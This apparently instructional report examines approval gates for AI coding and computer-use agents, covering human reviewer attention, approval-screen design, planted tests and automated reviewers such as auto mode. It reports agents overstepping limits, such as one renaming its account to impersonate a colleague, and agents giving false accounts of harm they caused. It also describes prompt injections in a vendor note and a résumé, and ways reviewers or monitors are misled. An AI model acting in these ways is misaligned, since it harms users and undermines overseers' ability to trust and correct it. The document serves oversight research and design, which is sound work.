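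The formula's most serious omission is harm, because it assumes that the agent can redo any step and lose only time, which isn't true of an irreversible step. Suppose an agent deletes old branches from a shared server at step 9 of a 30-step cleanup. A check at step 15 may reveal that it deleted the wrong ones, but rerunning the step won't bring them back. With a more reliable agent, the formula gives a longer interval between checks, so the user would find out even later.

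An irreversible step therefore needs its own approval gate immediately before it, however often the agent otherwise stops, and the designer should choose which steps to gate by their potential harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run that shows why an agent may need both regular checks and approval gates before particular actions. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A check every 14 steps would have shortened the wait, but restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. An approval gate before the renaming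 would have let someone stop it.

The user has to stop at such a gate anyway, so the harness can also prompt them to check the earlier steps. It can then restart the interval from that point.

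## What the reviewer needs to see

An approval can protect people only if the reviewer understands what will happen. When an agent stops for approval, the reviewer often sees only a command or a short description of the next step. Even an attentive reviewer can then approve something harmful, because the command may not reveal its effect or the danger may lie in an earlier step that the screen leaves out.

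### Commands that hide their effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting the files from a previous build and building the program again. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. In one of their two example projects, it deletes only the old build, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. A reviewer can't tell from the command alone which will happen.

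Short commands can be especially misleading. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code is in the file. A simple change can also be hard to recognize in a long command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Its approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to work through the script to learn that only one word would change.

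Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. Automatic approval, as in bypass mode, was a factor in 80 of them, uninformative prompts in 31, and both in six.

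These counts don't show how often approval prompts fail, because people rarely publish a report when a prompt works. They also can't show how many of the 80 users would have caught the problem if the agent had asked. But the two causes are probably connected. Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn approval off partly because the prompts are frequent and uninformative.

The agent's description is a poor substitute for seeing the effect. In the reports of harm and attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

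Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 31.8% said they check which file the request names. People may well overstate how carefully they read. Checking the file name is sensible but not always enough, because a command such as `make clean` names no file, and a file with a harmless name can have the wrong contents.

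### The invoice example

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a task in which the final request looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor the summary totals only. The agent then does the following:

1. It reads the invoices and a note from a vendor.
2. The note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
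3. It asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has the expected name. A rule allowing messages to the auditor would let the request through. But sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user has ruled out.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending the file to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself.

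Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the steps behind this statement. With a full log alone, the reviewer would have to find the step in which the agent selected the raw rows and realize that those rows are now in the attachment. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

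Ordinary software produces the statement from its own record of what the agent read and wrote, without using the agent's own account. For each file the agent creates, the software lists as sources everything the agent used to make it.

The screen should show whether the agent copied the invoice rows into the file or added them up. "Built from raw invoice rows" could be true even of a file that contains only totals, because the agent has to read the rows to add them up. A preview of the file would usually show which it did.

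### Testing four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested their screen on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four screens to decide on six harmless and six dangerous requests, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also included the user's instruction and a log of every step in order. The last screen contained the same facts as the log, but organized them around what approving would do. Comprehension is the share of questions about the request that people answered correctly.

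| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing them the full log instead of the short description cut dangerous approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organizing the same facts cut them by another 8.3 points, from 39 to 29 of 120 requests.

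That last step may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it includes zero. The evidence that organization saves time is slightly better, since the interval for the time difference just excludes zero.

From the simplest screen to the last, approvals of dangerous requests fell by 30.8 points while approvals of harmless ones fell by only 5.8, so people weren't simply refusing more of everything.

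Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the dangerous requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 dangerous requests whether they saw the log or the organized screen. If the agent had copied the invoice rows into a spreadsheet, turned the spreadsheet into a document and attached it, one sentence might be too short to explain the connection. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

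Reviewers would probably do worse at work than in the experiment, where half the requests were dangerous and sessions of about 20 minutes left little time for approval fatigue to set in. In a much larger experiment by Anthropic, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 45% for people using even the simplest screen in the smaller experiment.

The extra information also takes time to read. The organized screen added 16.9 seconds per decision compared with the short description, which costs about $0.70 at the earlier rate of $150 an hour. The additional wrongful refusals, at $2 each, cost about $0.12 per request, bringing the total to about $0.82. Reviewers using the organized screen caught another 30.8% of dangerous requests, so it is worth having when the expected harm per request is above about $2.70 (0.82 ÷ 0.308).

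With the invented figures from the earlier table of actions, a customer email has an expected harm of $2.50, just too little to justify the fuller screen. Deleting branches on a shared server has an expected harm of $40, which clearly justifies it. The calculation is rough because it uses median times and catch rates from an artificial experiment, but it suggests reserving the fuller screen for actions that could do serious damage.

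### When a clearer display makes people too confident

A display can be easier to use without making people's decisions much better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants mostly judged finished answers rather than pending actions, but they also had to find an error in a long record of an agent's work.

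The researchers began with the standard display, which lists the agent's steps alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that a shopping cart held three items. The participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

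The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on answers from completed tasks. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

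People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People in He and colleagues' experiment similarly trusted neatly numbered plans. A sensible series of steps can still include a wrong price or a wrong click, and a summary of the process tends to leave out such details.

In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with links to the full log and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Those who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but that is 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35, which isn't a meaningful gain.

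When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All these estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. If the rise is real, it could do harm, because someone who feels sure of an answer is less likely to check it again.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's highly visible green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. A check appeared beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own log, so if the log was wrong, the check was wrong too.

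In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the organized screen than with the log. The organized screen drew on an independent record and gave no verdict, and either feature might explain why the two experiments' results differ. But the experiments also used different tasks and displays, so comparing them can't show which feature, if either, is responsible.

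Hossain and colleagues also did not test whether people notice when the statement of consequences is wrong, as it sometimes will be. In a separate test on 120 violations, their software correctly flagged 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. With parts of the record missing, it flagged only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. A reviewer who relies on the statement would probably miss many of the same violations as the software.

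### Finding out what a command will do

The harness can often find out what a command does by running it in an enclosed copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. Wu and colleagues built a system that works this way:

1. It saves a snapshot of the workspace.
2. It runs the command with the network disconnected and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reports which files changed, which connections the command attempted, and whether it read any passwords.
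4. If the reviewer approves, it keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot.

In one test, a user asked for a database update with the command `make migrate`. The command also deleted three of the database's tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, a clear warning even to someone who never reads the code.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 102 dangerous tasks. Each had a twin with the same request and command but harmless code behind the command. The reviewer was an AI model, not a person. With the report, it blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins.

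People might score differently, but a person who sees only the request and command has the same problem, because the text is identical in both cases. The reports are also short enough for a person to read. In a separate set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 900 characters, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record.

A prediction was less useful than a trial run. When the AI reviewer predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, it prevented at least as much harm but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. An approval screen should therefore distinguish what the harness observed from what a model predicted.

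Zhong and colleagues move the user's review to the end of the task. Their system keeps the agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Before accepting, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent also sees the effects of each command and can undo them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, it undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task. For example, a script copied source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. The user could still have rejected the change, but only by noticing the deletion in the list.

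Neither method can undo an effect on the outside world, which is why Wu and colleagues disconnect the network. A trial run of the command to delete old branches would show an attempt to reach the shared server, but not which branches it would delete. A program can also behave differently the next time it runs, and malicious code may detect the trial and behave harmlessly until the real run.

### What to put on the screen

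The screen should show the user's limits word for word. In the invoice example, nothing looks wrong until the reviewer compares the file with the instruction "summary totals only", and by then the user may have forgotten the exact wording.

Setting limits in advance is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared several ways for people to supervise an agent's actions over a simulated day. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the 113 participants blocked less overreach with rules they had written than by approving each action. Most of these rules required the agent to ask first, and participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when it asked.

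The reviewer also needs to see the exact action and its effect, including whether anyone can reverse it. For an email, this means the recipient, the full text and the attachments. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone disliked one task because the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The action a person approves can also differ from the one that runs. Santos-Grueiro found this problem in 17 security advisories for agent products (*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, 2026). The harness should therefore tie each approval to the exact action and require new approval if anything relevant changes.

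Each claim on the screen should link to its evidence so that the reviewer can check it quickly. For example, the reviewer can confirm "this file contains 412 invoice rows" with one click. A general warning such as "this action may be risky" is less helpful because it contains nothing to verify. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, perhaps because the warnings made them feel that someone was looking out for them. *Are You Sure?* recommends warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to verify.

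The screen should also mark claims that nobody has checked. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested AI models that decided whether to approve risky actions. Each model read a claim that someone had authorized the action, with or without a note that the claim was unverified. Removing the note raised approvals from 5% to 60% for one model and from 9% to 98% for another. People may react less strongly, but they too could mistake an unverified claim for a fact if the screen doesn't mark it.

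Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block the violations it can detect and send uncertain cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. They tested a stricter version that also blocked uncertain cases. Across two agents, it cut attack runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 110 of 240 to 13. The agents completed 206 of 240 harmless runs, down from 214.

With some invented details, the approval screen for the invoices might look like this:

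```
You asked for:  "Summary totals only"
Action:         Email report.csv to the external auditor
File contents:  412 invoice rows, no totals       [Preview]
Source:         Copied from the supplier invoices [Show steps]
Can be undone:  No
Not known:      Why the agent copied the rows
```

If the user could only approve or refuse, a refusal would still leave the agent guessing what to do next. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Here the user could refuse the email, tell the agent to send the totals, and forbid it to share the raw rows by any other route.

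## Whether reviewers notice a dangerous request

A clear approval screen helps little if the reviewer approves without reading it. The usual explanation for careless approvals is approval fatigue from seeing too many requests. Anthropic described the problem in March 2026, reporting that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

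### What a 97% approval rate shows

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one of the 30 that deserve refusal.

The rate also doesn't show why people refuse. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 3% of requests are refusing about 30 for every dangerous one. They must be refusing most of those for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to do the job differently.

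The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that newer models made fewer bad requests. The two figures may also describe different people, because some users had switched to the automated reviewer in the meantime. A high approval rate isn't evidence that users trust the agent. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

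As with plans, of which users reject 39%, only a test with planted dangers can show how often people notice them.

### Anthropic's experiment

Before making its automated reviewer, auto mode, the default, Anthropic tested whether human reviewers notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

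Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in either group. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the early figure seems more important. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so preventing fatigue within a session would leave most of those commands uncaught.

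The testers may have noticed almost no dangerous commands late in a session. Claude Code users ordinarily refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, by that point they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts, so this is only a guess.

### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

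Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other cells in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer can stop a command, the two together catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone catches 89.0%, so the person adds about half a percentage point.

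One reason is that testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. Some commands were presumably harder to recognize as dangerous.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each review costs about $0.44, as assumed in the earlier break-even calculation, having a person review everything that auto mode allows is worth it only if a harmful action would cost more than about $77,000. That could justify human review before changes to a production database, but not before most commands.

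Letting the person overrule auto mode could be much worse than leaving the person out. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If people overruled the same share of blocks, the catch rate would fall from 89% to 13%. They would probably look harder at a command that auto mode had just blocked, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Which way the design could bias the result

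The experiment probably made the testers' catch rate too low. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that no harm could follow. They also knew less about what was normal for the project, and they may have known less about commands than typical users. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption that Willison quotes calls them "developers".

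Other features probably made the rate too high. People usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real dangerous command can look as ordinary as `make clean`. Only the displayed text changed, so the command may not have fitted what the agent was doing, which would have made it easier to spot.

The drop from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of fatigue. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves without reading gets through prompts faster, so careless testers may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Later prompts may also have differed, for example if the work had become more complicated. And after dozens of harmless prompts, testers may have reasonably inferred that the environment was safe.

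Anthropic was also deciding whether to stop showing these prompts by default, so it had a reason to choose commands and testers that made human review look ineffective. The announcement doesn't list the commands. It also gives no wrongful refusal rate for the experiment, so it doesn't show how much harmless work auto mode would have blocked to reach its 89% catch rate.

Still, only very large biases would change the conclusion. Even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss 59%.

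### People who are looking for danger

People do much better when they know danger is coming. Wauters (2026) reports in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

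Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases everything on the machine. So people can often recognize this kind of command, and many of Anthropic's testers probably failed because they weren't looking. The comparison is loose because the two groups saw different commands and the players had chosen to play a game about security.

The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which normally just deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

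Being on the lookout also helped less when the danger wasn't in the command itself. Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. This command runs the project's "analyze" script, and the history just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run malicious code.

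In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of people without a software background approved or denied all 18 actions of a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's instructions, and the group blocked 59.6% of those. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind.

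The table compares these results with the simplest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| Study | What people were doing | Share of requests to refuse | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding with an agent | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging requests | 50% | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% |
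| Wauters | Playing a game about threats | About 34% | About 66% |

Reviewers noticed dangerous requests least often, by far, in the study where such requests were rare and reviewers had other work to do, as is true of most real approvals. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

People can miss even more when nothing prompts them to make a decision. Li and colleagues had 303 people complete tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Of the participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Before the tasks, about three-quarters of all participants had said they often check an AI's output.

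### Older research on missed warnings

Researchers studied this kind of inattention long before AI agents existed, and they found several causes that probably apply to approval prompts as well.

Habituation means responding less to something as it keeps recurring. In a study of 25.4 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites this result and a 2020 review that found attention starting to decline after two or three exposures. If approval prompts work the same way, many testers in Anthropic's "early" group had already passed that point, and any who used coding agents at work had passed it long before the study.

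But people in the same browser study clicked through only about a third of Firefox's certificate warnings and a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings. Whether people heed a warning seems to depend heavily on its design and the kind of danger it describes.

People also get used to accepting consent dialogs without reading them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted more readily when the dialog looked like a software license agreement, which they were used to accepting unread. An approval prompt that looks the same for a file listing and a mass deletion encourages reviewers to approve both without reading.

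Hospital staff who hear frequent false alarms respond more slowly or start to ignore alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Clinicians respond similarly to computer reminders. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that each additional reminder during a visit made them about 30% less likely to accept one.

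Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research, including a 1993 flight-simulator experiment in which people did two tasks by hand while software watched the engine gauges. People noticed about 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A programmer who approves commands while thinking about something else is in much the same position, and a more reliable agent would make the problem worse.

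Rarity also makes things easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

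Part of the reason may be that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people. Rarity alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result, since people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment found 70% of targets even when targets appeared only 1% of the time, though searching was their only task.

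### Fewer prompts

Anthropic's early and late figures give a rough estimate of the benefit of fewer prompts. If removing routine prompts kept reviewers as alert as the testers were early in a session, their catch rate would rise from 13.6% to 17%. But if some of the removed prompts were for dangerous actions, those actions would run without review, so the change would catch more dangerous actions only if more than 80% of them still reached the reviewer (13.6 ÷ 17). The benefit could be larger if months of fewer prompts also weakened the habit of approving without reading.

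*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the review of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which the catch rate drops by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions went to the reviewer.

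In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when most routine actions needed approval, but never succeeded when only about a quarter did.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it and says a study with people is still needed. The assumption matters because a reviewer who starts at 100% has far more attention to lose than Anthropic's testers, who started at about 17%. With reviewers like them, sending fewer actions for approval would protect much less than in the simulation.

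The closest thing to a direct test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no benefit from showing reviewers fewer actions. One group saw all 18 actions, and another saw only the 10 that a model had picked out for approval, including all seven that went beyond the instructions. The second group blocked 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% for the first. The difference may be due to chance, and each group took only about two minutes to decide, which is too short for much fatigue. A fair test would compare people over days of real work.

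### Prompts that change

Varying how an approval prompt looks may slow reviewers' habituation to it. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found in brain scans that people's response to a security warning declined more slowly when its appearance kept changing. Nobody appears to have tested this on agent approvals, and a new color or layout gives the reviewer no new information about the command.

Warnings that interrupt people's work may help more. Li and colleagues found that 20% of participants noticed something wrong when a reminder appeared beside each of the agent's responses, and 25% did when a dialog stopped their work at suspicious output. Both rates are well above 8.6%, but most people still noticed nothing even with the dialog. The participants weren't approving actions, so the effect on approvals could differ.

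A designer could reserve an unusual prompt for the few actions that would do the most damage. For example, the user might have to type the name of a branch before the harness deletes it from a shared server. They would then have to read at least the name, which they could skip if approval took only one keypress. This would probably stop working if users had to do it dozens of times a day, because typing the name would become a habit too.

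### Planted tests

A company can run a small version of Anthropic's experiment on its own reviewers. The harness occasionally shows a dangerous command in place of a real one, records the reviewer's decision, and then tells the reviewer that it was a test. It does not run the dangerous command, even if the reviewer approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a missed test could trigger a break, retraining or a change of reviewer, but they did not evaluate this proposal.

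Planted tests are useful for measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous requests, but a reliable estimate takes many tests. A team needs about 180 to estimate a catch rate near 13.6% to within five percentage points. Ten reviewers who each get one test a week would take 18 weeks to complete them, so planted tests work better for judging a whole team's approval process than for judging one person.

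Whether the tests make people more careful is much less certain. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each case.

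One difficulty is that a designer would have to plant a great many fake dangerous requests to make danger feel common to reviewers. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, replacing one in 100 with a fake still means that only about 1% of the requests a reviewer sees appear dangerous. In visual search, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets even when targets appear 10% of the time. With so many fakes, reviewers would probably also start refusing more harmless requests.

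Any extra caution may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent to write code. Some of the code had a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and some had an obvious one that failed them. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

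Halfway through the same experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, including any defects they had missed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that telling people exactly what they missed could help more than just exposing them to a failure.

Asking reviewers how careful they were is a poor substitute for testing them. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although fixing a defect also takes time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They also warn that this is a form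 of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

### Rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. Nobody appears to have tested these on agent approvals either. If a fresh reviewer took over before fatigue set in, the catch rate might stay near Anthropic's early figure of 17%, which would still leave about five in six dangerous commands undetected. The new reviewer would also know less about what the agent was doing and why.

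Having two people review each request could help more. If each catches 13.6% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 25%. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to miss the same things, and each may rely on the other to look carefully. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, searching in pairs didn't help people find rare targets.

A different reviewer can still be valuable for what they know. The colleague who maintains `release-2024` would probably object to deleting it even after 50 other prompts.

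## Letting a second AI model approve

If people notice so few dangerous requests, a designer can have another AI model review them instead, since it checks the five-hundredth request as thoroughly as the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a reviewer of this kind in March 2026 as a research preview, and OpenAI released one for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. Both products keep the approval gate in the same place, but a model decides instead of a person.

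### How auto mode decides

When the agent requests an action, auto mode handles it in this order:

1. The harness applies the user's rules and lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches.
2. It lets through edits to files inside the project folder, apart from a few protected files, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, to a fast filter. This is a language model that gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
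4. If the filter answers yes, the same model goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The command that deletes old branches from a shared server would reach the filter because it is a shell command. Anthropic says auto mode would block it because the request was too vague to authorize the deletion.

Under its instructions, the reviewer must judge an action by what it would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script. The reviewer must also interpret permission narrowly. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission, and anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user agrees to it.

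If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, the harness refuses the action. This rule is easy to implement incorrectly. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews another's finished work. Testing showed that a canceled review could still count as completed.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that a branch belongs to it. The harness also removes the results of those actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could hide instructions there.

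Without the agent's explanations and results, the reviewer can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the reviewer then did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

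By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to the company's guide *Auto-review*. It can also look things up without changing anything. This reviewer could check who last worked on a branch, but text written by an attacker can also reach it.

The extra information seems to help only when the user has spelled out the limits of the request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that, across several models, showing the reviewer earlier results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the request stated its limits. When it didn't, the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. Knowing that a branch belongs to Dana helps only if the reviewer also knows that Dana's branches are off limits.

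### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Filter and second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions wrongly refused | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but never add a refusal. It therefore reduces wrongful refusals but increases misses.

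Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The filter alone would refuse about 850 harmless actions and catch about nine dangerous ones. Adding the second check would reduce the harmless refusals to about 40, but the reviewer would catch about eight dangerous actions instead of nine.

That trade can make sense even though a wrongful refusal usually requires only a retry, because auto mode calls in a person after 20 refusals in a session. At the filter's 8.5% rate, harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%, so users relying only on the filter would soon be approving prompts again. A team working on something very sensitive might still prefer to use just the filter.

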